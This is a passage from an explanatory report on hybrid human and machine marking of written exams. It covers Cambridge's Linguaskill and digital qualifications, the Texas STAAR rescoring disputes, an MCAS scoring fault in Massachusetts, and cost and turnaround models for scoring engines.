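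Cambridge also used the examiners' marks on routed answers to train the engine further, and expected the large share of answers marked by humans to fall as the engine improved.

### Linguaskill returns to examiners

In September 2023 Evelina Galaczi, Cambridge's director of English research, still described the 2020 arrangement on the Cambridge English website. An examiner stepped in when the engine was not completely confident, and results came within 48 hours. Cambridge replaced the test country by country during 2024 and 2025, according to Cambridge English's *Linguaskill is being enhanced*. The new version is a certificated exam covering levels B1 to C2, and Cambridge English presents it as suitable for high-stakes use.

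The human share of marking did not fall in the new Linguaskill test. Cambridge English's *Quality Assurance for Linguaskill Speaking & Writing*, dated 2024, describes examiners marking both the spoken and written answers, with at least three sharing each speaking test so that one person's severity cannot decide the result. It does not mention an engine. Cambridge's *Where your world grows*, part of its 2025 annual report, lists engines for the new test as still "in development". According to Cambridge English's *How results are presented*, results now take three to five days for small groups at a test centre and six to eight days for people tested remotely.

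Cambridge has not explained the change, but the 2020 design suggests a likely reason. An engine is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, and Cambridge had changed the tasks and added a level at the top. Until examiners have marked enough answers to the new tasks, an engine has little training data, and a sensible uncertainty rule would send nearly every answer to examiners. The higher stakes may also have made Cambridge more cautious. For IELTS, which Cambridge owns jointly with the British Council and the Australian company IDP, examiners mark all the speaking and writing, as the regulator Ofqual noted in its 2026 *Notice of a monetary penalty in respect of Cambridge English*.

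### Cambridge's digital writing exams

Cambridge adopted routing for the digital version of its Cambridge English Qualifications, a long-established family of exams used in schools around the world. Each exam targets one level, and candidates choose which to take, such as B1 Preliminary or B2 First. Hybrid marking of the writing papers started at B1 and B2, and by mid-2026 Cambridge English's *Digital qualifications* also listed A2 and C1. Results come in five to ten working days.

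In Cambridge English's *A guide to hybrid marking of Writing*, the engine marks every answer first. Each exam has its own engine, trained on tens of thousands of answers that examiners had marked. Answers then reach an examiner in three ways:

- A confidence model, a separate program that estimates how far to trust the engine's mark, picks out doubtful ones.
- Other systems look for unusual answers that may be malpractice.
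- Cambridge also draws a random sample to monitor the engine.

Separate malpractice checks are necessary because a confidence model may not flag a memorised essay. IELTS's *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity* recommends such checks for automarking engines in general. The random sample is the only part of the design that shows examiners answers whose marks raised no concern. How large it must be to find rare errors is a separate problem. *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* proposed a method between random and rule-based selection, which samples answers for a second marking by a human based on past agreement between human and machine marks.

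A candidate can get either the engine's mark or an examiner's, and Cambridge promises that any engine mark it releases is as reliable as a certified examiner's. It tells candidates to prepare as before and to write for the person named in the task. A candidate who thinks a result is unfair complains through the exam centre, as with the paper test. Cambridge says that examiners mark "a percentage" of the answers, but neither the guide nor the website gives the figure, so an outsider can't tell whether "hybrid" means that examiners mark five per cent of the writing or eighty.

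### What Cambridge's own research suggests about the rate

The closest thing to a current figure for the share of answers sent to examiners comes from *Enhancing Marker Scoring Accuracy through Ordinal Confidence Modelling in Educational Assessments*, in which Chakravarty, Brenchley and colleagues (2025) tested confidence models on an unnamed high-stakes English exam. The researchers all worked for Cambridge, but their figures are not the rates of a live exam.

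Candidates wrote two answers, each marked out of 20, and the total placed them at one of three levels. The researchers trained an engine on 100,000 answers and the confidence models on another 231,603. For the final test, 15 examiners each marked both answers from 322 candidates. The researchers treated the examiners' adjusted average as the correct mark, which is much more accurate than relying on one examiner. The engine alone put 91.6 per cent of candidates at the correct level. This figure is not comparable with Linguaskill's 56.8 per cent, because the writing exam had three levels instead of six and the marks treated as correct contained less error.

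The confidence model is also designed to catch a different error from the Linguaskill rules. It estimates the probability that the engine has put the answer in the right level. An answer near a boundary between levels can go to an examiner even if the engine's score is only one point off, while an answer in the middle of a level can pass with a larger error. That suits an exam whose users mainly look at the level, but it gives less protection to a candidate whose university asks for a particular score.

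The researchers then varied the threshold for release. As in the Linguaskill figures, they counted every answer that the engine did not release as correct. The results for the model that released the most marks at full agreement were:

| Candidates at the correct level | Engine marks released | Answers sent to examiners |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47% | 53% |
| 99% | 68% | 32% |
| 98% | 74% | 26% |
| 97% | 80% | 20% |

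Raising the share of correct levels from 97 to 99 per cent means sending examiners about 12 more answers in every hundred, and reaching 100 per cent takes another 21. The 100 per cent figure is also uncertain, because the researchers report no separate set of candidates for choosing the threshold and the released marks amount to only about 150 complete tests. Even with no errors among those tests, the true rate of wrong levels could be as high as 2 per cent.

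The paper claims that another version of the model could release 99 per cent of marks with at least 95 per cent of candidates at the correct level. This cannot be right for the 322 candidates in the test, because the engine alone put 27 of them at the wrong level. If it released 99 per cent of its marks, only about six answers would go to examiners. They could correct the levels of at most six of the 27, leaving no more than 93.5 per cent of candidates at the correct level. The release rate may come from a different set of answers, but Chakravarty and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

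They also report an F1 score of 0.97 for their best model. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it counts each correct mark the model releases as a success. Since the engine was right more than nine times in ten, releasing every mark unchecked would have scored 0.96. The table of release rates is therefore much more informative. On this evidence, an organisation that wanted no more than one candidate in a hundred placed at the wrong level should expect examiners to mark about a third of the answers.

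Research on newer language models has found the same trade-off. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) combined several signals of uncertainty and got more accurate marks for the same amount of human work, but accuracy still rose with the share of answers that people marked. General-purpose models' ratings of their own confidence do not provide a usable signal. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each gave nearly the same number every time, and for two of the three, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. An examination board that used those ratings to choose answers for examiners would do no better than choosing at random, and slightly worse with two of the models.

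## What happened when school examinations adopted hybrid marking?

Unlike Cambridge, Texas publishes the share of writing that human examiners mark, question by question, for a compulsory state test. Schools there have challenged the test's marks in growing numbers since 2024, which has created an unusually full public record of what people outside a testing organisation found when they questioned an engine's marking.

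### How Texas divides the marking

Pupils in Texas take STAAR, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, from third grade through high school. The state uses the results to grade schools from A to F. If a school fails five years in a row, the education commissioner must close it or replace the district's elected board.

A Texas law capped multiple-choice questions at 75 per cent of the points from the 2022–23 school year, and the redesigned test of 2023 had six to seven times as many written answers as the old one. According to the Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals' ruling in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), the 2024 tests produced about 15.8 million written answers, and the law gave the state 21 days to mark them and report the results. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, said that marking them all by hand would cost an extra $15–20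 million a year. In December 2023 it began using a scoring engine.

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) sets out the rules. The engine marks every answer in English first, and at least 25 per cent then go to examiners. Some go because the engine has low confidence in its mark, often when the answer lies on the border between two marks. Others have unusual content, such as words that were not in the engine's training data. The rest are a random sample that the agency uses to monitor the engine, as The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024. In every case the examiner's mark replaces the engine's. Examiners mark all the answers to the Spanish version of the test.

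The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading tests, gives the numbers for 9.69 million answers:

| Why an examiner marked the answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual content | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The examiners did not see the engine's marks. Two of them marked each essay, and an expert settled any difference of more than a point. The essay was worth ten points, six for ideas and four for language conventions.

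The system used a confidence model, as Cambridge does, and sent examiners the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence. Examiners ended up with well over a tenth because the agency retrained the engine on live answers soon after the test and re-marked everything, and each version of the engine sent its own lowest tenth. A rule like this sends about the same number of answers whether the engine is good or bad.

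In its 2023 document, the agency said that answers with unusual content would go to examiners, including very short answers, copied answers and answers in another language. A local school official told trustees the same thing, according to the San Antonio Report. But by spring 2024, six of the engine's nine labels for unusual answers led to an automatic zero with no human reading. These six covered blanks, refusals such as "I don't know", answers mainly in Spanish, very short answers, repeated text and text copied from the question or the reading passage.

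About 10 per cent of essays, or some 320,000, got a zero this way. Most of them surely deserved it, since "very short" meant eight words or fewer. The copying rule, which gave a zero to nearly 4 per cent of essays, is more debatable. It applied when 80 per cent of an essay matched the source, whereas the examiners' own copying code was for an answer that "lacks any original writing".

The random sample appears to have left out all the automatic zeros. It covered 9.0 per cent of essays, exactly a tenth of the 90 per cent that remained. If one of these rules gave a zero by mistake, the state's main check on the engine could not have revealed it.

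The agency has also considered sending examiners fewer of the unusual answers. Examiners gave a zero to between 97 and 100 per cent of the answers with unfamiliar vocabulary, so the agency suggested that these might not need a human reading. But on the third-grade essay, about 50 children would then have lost the points that an examiner gave them.

### The complaints about zeros

Complaints began with the engine's first live use. According to the teachers' union Texas AFT, about eight in ten written answers on the English II exam scored zero in autumn 2023, compared with about a quarter that spring, when people marked everything. The agency replied that most pupils who take STAAR in December are retaking a test after a low score, which probably explains much of the increase in zeros.

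That explanation does not account for Lewisville, a district where some pupils take the test for the first time in December. Its superintendent, Lori Rapp, reported a "drastic increase" in zeros. The agency's other explanation might apply. In December 2022 only a blank answer could score zero, but the redesigned mark scheme also allowed a zero for an answer with no coherent structure or evidence. Rapp said the district could not tell whether the question or the engine was responsible.

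ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from a regional service centre for schools, says that the zeros were correct because pupils had written off-topic answers or not answered the question. Many superintendents were not persuaded, and the spring results added to their doubts. Dallas superintendent Stephanie Elizalde told NBC DFW that 45 to 50 per cent of pupils were scoring zero, depending on the grade.

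The random sample from spring 2024 is the best evidence on whether the engine was too harsh. On short answers, the engine gave the same mark as the examiners 87.1 per cent of the time, while two examiners agreed with each other 84.8 per cent of the time. On essays, the engine's average mark for ideas was higher than the examiners' in seven of the eight grades. For language conventions, it was higher in four grades and lower in four. The engine had been retrained on some of these answers, which makes the figures look slightly too good, but a consistently harsh engine would not produce them. The main gap in this evidence is that the sample did not include the automatic zeros.

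In August 2024 five districts sued to stop the state publishing school ratings based on that year's tests, and 28 more joined. A trial judge blocked the ratings, but the appeals court reversed that decision on 3 July 2025. Andrew Ho, a Harvard testing specialist who sits on the state's advisory committee, had testified that the evidence pointed to "a real decline in achievement" rather than to the scoring system. The districts had offered no expert testimony, only the doubts of experienced administrators, which the court held were not evidence about a technical question.

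The ruling is only weak support for the engine, because the court was asked whether the commissioner had broken the law, and the law does not mention marking by hand or by machine. A dissenting opinion would have let the districts seek more of the state's data before the court dismissed the case. Without that data, outside experts would have had little to analyse.

The court also dismissed the districts' success in getting marks raised, reasoning that a disagreement between an examiner and an engine does not show "which one was 'right'". That is logically correct, but Texas has already decided to trust the examiner's mark, which under its own rules replaces the engine's whenever an answer has both.

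### What the reviews found

A school district or a parent can ask for an examiner to re-mark a written answer. The fee is $50, which the state waives if the score goes up. Reviews were once rare, but requests for reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026, about 21 per cent of the requests. The share for 2025 was 28 per cent as of July that year, when some reviews were still unfinished.

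The state plays down these corrections. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reported that scores changed on fewer than 0.5 per cent of all written reading answers in 2026. That figure is true but not very informative, because schools asked for reviews of at most 2 per cent of the 3.2 million tests, and nobody knows how many of the other scores would have gone up on review.

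The districts' figure of 21 or 28 per cent is also hard to interpret. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the examiners gave different marks for ideas on about 46 per cent of essays, and neither consistently marked much higher. If a district sent in essays chosen at random, the examiners' mark for ideas would be higher than the engine's about 23 per cent of the time. A review can't lower a score, so the district would see only the increases. Increases would be less common for short answers and more common if the district carefully chose doubtful essays. Ordinary variation in essay marks would therefore produce roughly the statewide rate, even with an engine that was fair on average.

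The third-grade results in 2025 were different. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (Dallas Morning News, 2025) reported that 35 per cent of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted came back with higher scores. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests among them, 85 per cent gained points, and nearly 40 per cent gained four or more on the ten-point scale. Across the state, scores rose on about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests that districts submitted.

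Ordinary variation can't fully explain why marks moved so far and so often in one grade, although a state official had told another district that such differences reflected "the inherent variability in evaluating writing". "What happened in third grade?" Elizalde asked. An automatic rule may have given zeros to real essays. In 2024 the rules had given a zero to about 16 per cent of third-grade essays, a larger share than in any other grade. But this explanation is a guess, and the examiners who first marked some of these tests may also have been at fault.

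Whatever the cause, the districts brought the anomaly to light by paying for reviews. Dallas took a financial risk, since its 5,420 requests would have cost about $176,000 at $50 for each score that stayed the same. Ben Jones, the principal of a Dallas high school where most pupils come from low-income families, doubted that parents there would have risked $50. Seven of his pupils went from failing to passing their English exam after the reviews. A similar pupil in a district that did not request reviews would still have a failing score.

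The reviews also exposed weaknesses in the human marking. Of the scores raised in 2026, the engine had given 58 per cent and examiners 42 per cent, or more than 5,000. Examiners had marked only about a quarter of the answers, so their marks were about twice as likely to be raised as the engine's. This does not mean that examiners are worse markers, since they get the borderline answers, on which any two people are more likely to disagree.

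The pattern was the opposite in TELPAS, the state's test for pupils learning English, in which an engine marks both speech and writing. The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English* (2024) reported that between 17 and 23 per cent of answers had been sent to examiners in earlier years, yet the engine had given more than 95 per cent of the scores that later went up on review. Only 9 to 13 per cent of the reviewed speaking tests went up, so the engine was not wildly wrong, but the examiners' marks held up better than the engine's.

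Arlington, another large district, appealed against the 2025 ratings of six schools and paid more than $170,000 for the state to re-mark 4,300 tests by hand. Six schools rose by a letter grade and 38 others gained points, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*. The commissioner, Mike Morath, acknowledged errors in how the state had processed some scores, which does not necessarily mean that the engine had marked them wrongly. The district's overall rating rose from 76 to 77. One elementary school went from an F to a D, which matters because five failures in a row can close a school.

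Soon after the August 2026 ratings, the state made another set of corrections, which is easy to confuse with the reviews. It gave about 27,200 pupils extra credit for text entries, which are answers of a number, a word or a short phrase. The Texas Tribune reported that the engine had marked none of these answers. The agency's specialists found the problem in their annual review, in which they look for answers that deserve credit but do not fit the original rules, such as "ferst" for "first". In this case a check inside the system did find the errors, probably because someone was reading the rejected answers and considering whether they deserved a point.

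The agency told The Austin Chronicle in May 2026 that if the engine's marks do not match the examiners' closely enough, it pauses the marking, reprograms the engine and re-marks all the affected answers. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, worried more that over the years "people stop checking."

### Massachusetts: a teacher and one zero

Before using its engine in live marking, Massachusetts's education department had it re-mark answers to one essay question from the 2017 tests. The department found very high agreement with expert examiners and extended the trial to nearly 400,000 answers from 2018 (Massachusetts DESE, 2019). In live marking, the engine marks the essays and an examiner also marks 10 per cent of them to check for discrepancies.

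In the summer of 2025 the engine gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the errors came out after a teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed in mid-July that pupils' scores did not fit their essays and told the principal and district leaders. An assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, re-marked three of the essays. The engine's scores for two of them were off by one and two points. It had given the third a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

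The department then had its contractor, Cognia, investigate and re-mark the affected essays. It blamed a temporary technical fault and said it had resolved the problem by early August. It also said the fault had affected one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but its own total works out at nearly ten essays per district.

If examiners had second-marked a random tenth of the essays, they would have marked about 140 of the 1,400 affected by the fault, and some of their marks should have differed from the machine's by as much as a zero against a six. Either the fault occurred after the second marking, or nobody acted on the examiners' marks. The second is quite possible if the department looked mainly at overall agreement, because 140 wrongly marked essays among 75,000 would lower the agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. To find the fault, someone would have had to look at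 the largest individual disagreements.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people mark only 10 per cent might not yet be enough. Doubling the share would have raised the expected number of faulty essays in the sample from 140 to 280, but 140 would have been enough for anyone checking them one by one to notice the fault. The Lowell teacher found it through the department's other safeguard, a period each year when districts receive preliminary results and can report problems. But that safeguard depends on a teacher who knows the pupil and rereads the essay.

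### New Hampshire, Australia and New Zealand

New Hampshire's contractor, Cambium, which also supplies the engine in Texas, normally had the engine mark most essays and sent 15 to 25 per cent to examiners. In 2024 the state went back to human marking because Cambium had not yet trained the engine on the state's new essay questions, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported. Cambridge's new Linguaskill test seems to have returned to examiners for a similar reason.

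Australian ministers dropped the plan for hybrid marking of the NAPLAN writing test before it began, so it is unknown whether human checks would have caught the engine's mistakes. Teachers stopped the plan by attacking the evidence for it, whereas the Texas districts went to court when the engine was already in use and failed to stop it.

New Zealand has gone ahead with machine marking of its school literacy tests. In 2026 the Otago Daily Times article *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* reported a union's warning about the risks. The principle in the headline is about who should do the marking, so the authorities could not answer it just by showing that their engine agrees with examiners.

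## What does hybrid marking cost, and how much time does it save?

Most of the cost of marking essays is examiners' pay, so the simplest way to compare designs is to count human markings. In one human marking, one examiner reads one answer and gives it a mark. The example below excludes the cost of running the engine, and its percentages are invented.

### A simple cost model

Hybrid marking has a fixed cost for each question and a further cost for each answer. The fixed cost covers the answers that examiners mark to train the engine, the checks on whether it works, and the monitoring once it is live. The cost per answer depends mainly on how many answers examiners still mark. With *S* for the set-up cost, *r* for the average number of human markings per answer and *N* for the number of answers, the total is

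cost = *S* + *rN*

If two examiners mark every answer and a third marks 5 per cent, *r*, the average number of examiner marks per answer, is 2.05. If one examiner marks every answer, an engine checks every mark and a second examiner marks 10 per cent of answers, *r* is 1.10. If the engine marks first and examiners mark 25 per cent of answers, *r* is 0.25. Suppose training the engine for one question takes 3,000 answers, each marked twice, so *S* is 6,000.

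| Arrangement | Markings per answer | Total for 2,000 answers | Total for 8,000 answers | Total for 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two examiners | 2.05 | 4,100 | 16,400 | 205,000 |
| One examiner | 1.00 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| One examiner, engine check | 1.10, plus set-up | 8,200 | 14,800 | 116,000 |
| Engine first, 25% to examiners | 0.25, plus set-up | 6,500 | 8,000 | 31,000 |

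Engine-first marking is cheaper than a single examiner only above 8,000 answers to the question, and cheaper than two examiners from about 3,300. The engine check never costs less than a single examiner, because it adds to the examiner's work. It saves money only for an organisation that would otherwise pay two examiners.

The break-even point against a single examiner is *S* ÷ (1 − *r*), so it rises steeply as examiners mark a larger share of the answers.

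| Share marked by examiners | Answers needed to beat a single examiner |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 |
| 25% | 8,000 |
| 50% | 12,000 |
| 80% | 30,000 |
| 100% | Never |

Examiners probably marked 70 to 90 per cent of Linguaskill speaking tests in 2020. At those rates the break-even point would be between 20,000 and 60,000 answers.

On the GRE, the saving depended heavily on the tolerance. Including second markings, the trial that Monaghan and Bridgeman reported needed about 1.15 markings per essay, and the tighter tolerance that ETS later chose needed about 1.44. That is 30 per cent fewer than the 2.05 in the example, where a 10 per cent rate of second markings would have saved 46 per cent. ETS gave up about a third of the possible saving to protect against the engine's bias.

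Two of the model's assumptions often overstate the cost of set-up. An organisation can train the engine on live answers, which examiners would have to mark once anyway. If the first 3,000 live answers serve as the training sample, the break-even point falls from 8,000 to 7,000, but the engine cannot start until examiners have marked them. A second marking also costs less than a first. Topol, Olson and Roeber (2014), in *ASAP Pricing Study*, put it at about 67 per cent of the cost of the first, presumably because the company has already recruited and trained its examiners. At that rate, the 3,000 training answers cost about 5,000 units instead of 6,000.

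### Published prices

The *ASAP Pricing Study* is the most detailed public source on what testing companies charged. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for the study after sponsoring the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a competition between essay-scoring engines, in 2012 and 2013. Topol and his colleagues interviewed seven of the eight main companies, received price estimates from four, and added the bids that three companies had made for a contract in Michigan.

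Each human marking of a long essay cost $1.25 to $1.75. Companies charged $1,100 to $6,000 to train an engine on one question, apart from one very low quotation. Prices per machine-marked answer ranged from less than a cent to $2.20, because some companies assumed they could use their existing engine and others assumed they would have to rebuild it. The Michigan bids were much closer together, at 10 to 35 cents.

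Topol and colleagues used these figures to estimate the cost of marking one long essay question. In their hybrid design, examiners check 20 per cent of answers and mark another 5 per cent that the engine cannot handle. In the all-human design, a second examiner marks 20 per cent of answers.

| Answers | Hybrid, per answer | All human, per answer | Examiners' share of the hybrid cost |
|---|---|---|---|
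| 500,000 | $0.64–1.26 | $1.54–2.10 | 35–50% |
| 1 million | $0.51–0.99 | $1.52–2.09 | 44–63% |
| 2.25 million | $0.41–0.86 | $1.51–2.08 | 50–77% |
| 5 million | $0.38–0.75 | $1.51–2.08 | 58–82% |

The price of human marking per answer hardly changes with volume, while the engine's price per answer falls. In the largest programmes, most of the money in a "machine" design therefore goes to examiners, so it matters little that the simple model leaves out the engine's running cost. The omission matters more for smaller programmes. At 500,000 answers, the engine's fee per answer was 0.2 to 0.4 times the price of one human marking. A fee of 0.2 times that price would raise the break-even point in the example from 8,000 answers to about 10,900.

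The study's summary puts the cost of machine marking at 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of human marking for the largest programmes and 30 to 80 per cent for the smallest. The low end of each range compares the cheapest engine with the most expensive examiners, and the high end compares the most expensive engine with the cheapest examiners. Most buyers would fall between these extremes.

These prices are more than a decade old, and the gap is probably wider now because wages have risen and computing has become much cheaper. The study also priced the most favourable case, long essays, which cost the most to mark by hand and on which the engines in the competition matched examiners. The engines did worse on answers of fewer than 150 words, where there is also less to save because marking by hand costs less, from about 60 cents.

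The price for training an engine does not include the examiners' marks that it learns from. At the study's prices, marking 3,000 long essays twice costs roughly $6,300 to $8,800, more than any of the companies charged for the training. Topol and colleagues also list costs that depend little on the number of answers, such as $10,000 to $50,000 for a study of whether the marks are valid and up to $20,000 for an outside audit. At $1.50 a marking, a $50,000 study costs as much as 33,000 human markings. That would add little to a large programme's costs, but it could cancel out a small programme's savings.

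### Why the US national assessment saves so little

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track standards across the country. It is not a high-stakes test, because pupils get no individual scores, but its costs are unusually well documented. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) puts marking at about $3.2 million a year, or $8 for each pupil tested, which is 1.8 per cent of the budget. The American Enterprise Institute's *The National Assessment of Educational Progress Recompete* (2024) also puts marking at several million dollars a year, compared with about $30 million for the contract to develop the questions.

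The federal agency in charge of NAEP expected an engine to halve the cost of hand marking in the reading and mathematics tests for grades 4 and 8. It planned to use the engine for 70 per cent of the hand-marked reading questions and 40 per cent of those in mathematics, while people still marked 5 to 10 per cent of the answers to each question. The projected saving was $2.5 million every two years, for an initial investment of $2.5 million. The programme would therefore recover this investment in two years and then save 0.7 per cent of its annual budget.

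NAEP saves little money because it asks many questions of relatively few pupils. Each question gets between 2,000 and 30,000 answers per round of testing, and NAEP typically uses it in about four rounds. The National Academies put the usual threshold for saving money at around 30,000 answers per question, and did not expect the scoring engine to pay for itself on tests that only a national sample takes.

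That threshold of 30,000 answers is almost four times the 8,000 in the example, and the difference roughly reflects the costs that the example leaves out. If people mark 5 to 10 per cent of the answers, using an engine for 30,000 answers saves about 28,000 human markings. For the organisation only to break even at that point, set-up and engine fees must together equal the cost of 28,000 markings, but the example allowed for only 6,000. The validity studies and audits that Topol and colleagues priced could account for much of the difference.

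### What Texas saved

The reading tests that Texas gave in spring 2024 had only 24 written questions, and each drew at least 356,000 answers. At that scale, setting up the scoring engine adds very little to the work. The Texas Tribune reported that the engine learned from 3,000 answers, each marked twice by people, which comes to 144,000 markings for 24 questions. Some of these were not an extra cost, because two people mark every written answer in the state's field tests, according to ESC Region 13, and the state education agency also uses field-test answers to train its examiners.

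Under the Texas Education Agency's rules, two examiners read every human-marked essay, and a second examiner read a quarter of the human-marked short answers. The 942,000 essays and 1.8 million short answers marked by people therefore took about 4.1 million readings, not counting those by the experts who settled disagreements. Marking all 9.7 million answers by hand under the same rules would have taken about 14.5 million readings. The engine cut human marking by 72 per cent, from about 1.5 readings per answer to 0.43.

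The costs and savings are harder to establish because Texas officials have used the same figure, $15–20 million a year, for different things. The Texas Tribune reported it in April 2024 as the saving from the engine. San Antonio Report gave it as the expected cost of keeping full human marking. Dallas Express, citing the state's spokesperson, gave it as the estimated cost of human marking presented to legislators in August 2022. The figure cannot be both the saving and the whole cost of human marking, because the state still pays examiners to mark more than a quarter of the answers.

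The Texas Education Agency's 2023 description of its marking process contains no costs or staff numbers. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, an article by the Texas educators' association ATPE, cites a forecast from a question-and-answer page on the agency's website of savings of more than $15 million a year. In 2026 an agency representative told The Austin Chronicle that the net saving between 2023 and 2024 had been about $9.8 million.

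The forecast and the result are compatible if $15–20 million was the cost of marking everything by hand. Removing 72 per cent of the human markings would then save $10.7–14.3 million. A net saving of $9.8 million would mean the engine cost between $0.9 million and $4.5 million, or about 6 to 29 cents for each of the year's 15.8 million answers. Topol and colleagues had estimated 5 to 35 cents for programmes with more than 1.5 million pupils. This calculation applies the reading tests' proportions to every subject and assumes that "net" means after paying for the engine, which the agency has not confirmed. If the $15–20 million was a forecast of the saving itself, Texas achieved between half and two-thirds of it.

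The staff numbers conflict too. Jose Rios, the agency's director of student assessment, told The Texas Tribune that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary examiners in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. A representative told The Austin Chronicle that the state had hired almost 10,000 fewer, down from about 15,000. The larger count may include some people more than once because they were hired for several rounds of tests in a year, but the agency has not explained the difference. Staff fell by about two-thirds in both accounts, close to the 72 per cent fall in markings, so the proportion is more trustworthy than either headcount.

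Some of the cost has also moved to school districts. The San Antonio Report notes that the $50 fee for re-marking an answer predates the engine, but districts now pay it far more often. About 51,000 of the reading-test reviews in 2026 left the score unchanged. At $50 each, those reviews cost about $2.6 million, roughly a quarter of what the state said it saved in 2024. Some districts would have requested reviews under human marking too, since human examiners had given many of the marks that were raised.

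The fee is also far above the price of marking an answer, which was less than $2 in 2013. Kelly Kovacs, the chief academic officer of a district near San Antonio, thought the state charged it to stop districts from sending back every test. ESC Region 13 says a district must provide a purchase order number with each request, so it must commit the money before it knows whether the mark will rise.

The state's minimum of 25 per cent human marking is a policy choice, so the agency has in effect decided to bear its cost. The share in 2024 was slightly higher, partly because two versions of the engine each sent their doubtful cases to examiners. The agency considered sending only those from the final version, but it proposed to bring the share back to 25 per cent if it fell short, by flagging more answers or enlarging the random sample. A much more accurate engine would therefore save Texas little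 more than the present one does unless the agency lowered the minimum.

Texas will also have to train engines for a new test, which replaces STAAR from the 2027–28 school year (Texas Education Agency, *Overview of House Bill 8*, 2025). This will change costs less than you might expect, because the agency usually publishes its questions after using them in a live test and so already trains the engine on new ones each year.

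### How much faster are results?

An engine marks an essay in seconds. A spokesperson for the Texas agency told the Gatesville Messenger (*Texas will use computers to grade written answers on STAAR exams*) that hybrid marking was "faster and at a lower cost". But how long candidates wait for their scores depends only loosely on whether an engine marks first.

| Test | Who marks | Time to results |
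|---|---|---|
| GMAT essays, before 1999 | Two examiners | Two to three weeks |
| Linguaskill speaking, 2020 | Engine first, most tests also to examiners | Within 48 hours |
| Linguaskill, current version | Examiners | Three to five days at a test centre, six to eight days for remote tests |
| Cambridge's digital school exams | Engine first for writing, some answers to examiners | Five to ten working days |
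| Texas school tests | Engine first, about 28% of reading answers to examiners | 21 days allowed by law |

Linguaskill's 48-hour turnaround is the most striking figure, but the engine explains only part of it. If examiners marked at least 70 per cent of the tests, most candidates who got their results within two days had their tests marked by a person. Cambridge must have had examiners available at short notice for a fairly small and steady flow of tests. Marking is also not the only source of delay. Examiners mark the current version of the test wherever candidates sit it, but those who take it remotely wait about three days longer, probably because Cambridge checks their recordings for cheating.

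Engines speed up results less than they speed up marking, partly because a pupil's result is not complete until every answer has a mark. A Texas pupil writes three answers in the reading test. If each has a 28 per cent chance of going to an examiner, and the chances are unrelated, 63 per cent of pupils have at least one answer that a person must mark. In a test with ten written answers, the figure would be 96 per cent. The true shares are somewhat lower, because a pupil who has one answer sent to an examiner is probably more likely to have others sent too, but far more than 28 per cent of pupils still have to wait for an examiner.

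Human marking can also delay machine marking. Texas retrains its engine on live answers, so the engine cannot produce final marks until examiners have marked the answers used for retraining. In its report on spring 2024, the Texas Education Agency listed getting those human marks back sooner as something to improve. Topol and colleagues point out that, however quickly the engine produces its file of marks, somebody must also review the file and correct any problems before releasing it.

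An organisation can use a reduction in human marking to save money or to report results sooner. If Texas had kept all its examiners, they could have finished in a little over a quarter of the time, because they had 72 per cent less to mark. Instead it dismissed about two-thirds of them, which left each of the rest with about 15 per cent less work. By this rough estimate, Texas used nearly all the reduction to save money. That was sensible, because a state that already has to report within 21 days gains little by reporting in ten. A university applicant with a visa deadline might well prefer faster results.

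### Validation, and the price of full human review

General-purpose language models appear to remove most of the set-up cost, because they can mark answers without a training sample. Williamson describes the prospect of using one system for many tasks as a significant attraction. If the organisation in the example still had examiners mark 500 answers twice to check the model's marks, set-up would fall from 6,000 markings to 1,000, and the break-even point from 8,000 answers to about 1,300. Machine marking would then be worthwhile for questions that far fewer pupils answer.

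The cost of checking the marking system is hard to reduce. Williamson cites Casabianca and colleagues (2024) to show that researchers can apply the established frameworks for validating marks to current AI systems. Those frameworks require much more than agreement with examiners on a few hundred answers, including evidence about which features of an answer the marks depend on and whether the marks are fair to different groups of candidates. That evidence is harder to gather for a language model than for an engine built from chosen features, and Williamson concludes that it has to be specific to the qualification, its candidates and its types of question. An organisation that rents a model would presumably have to repeat much of the work when the supplier replaces it.

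Language models could also raise the running cost. Their ratings of their own confidence have been little help in identifying doubtful answers, so an organisation without a better signal would have to send examiners a larger share of answers to catch the same number of errors. If examiners review 50 per cent of answers, a system that takes 1,000 markings to set up still breaks even at only 2,000 answers, but the saving on a large examination falls from 75 per cent to 50.

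Williamson warns that having a person review every answer can cancel the saving from machine marking. How much of the saving is lost depends on how many human readings the organisation already pays for. ETS could have a person read every GRE essay and still save money because it had been paying for two readings of each. England's examination boards mostly pay for one, so if they added an engine and still had an examiner mark every script, they would pay for the engine on top of the same number of human readings.

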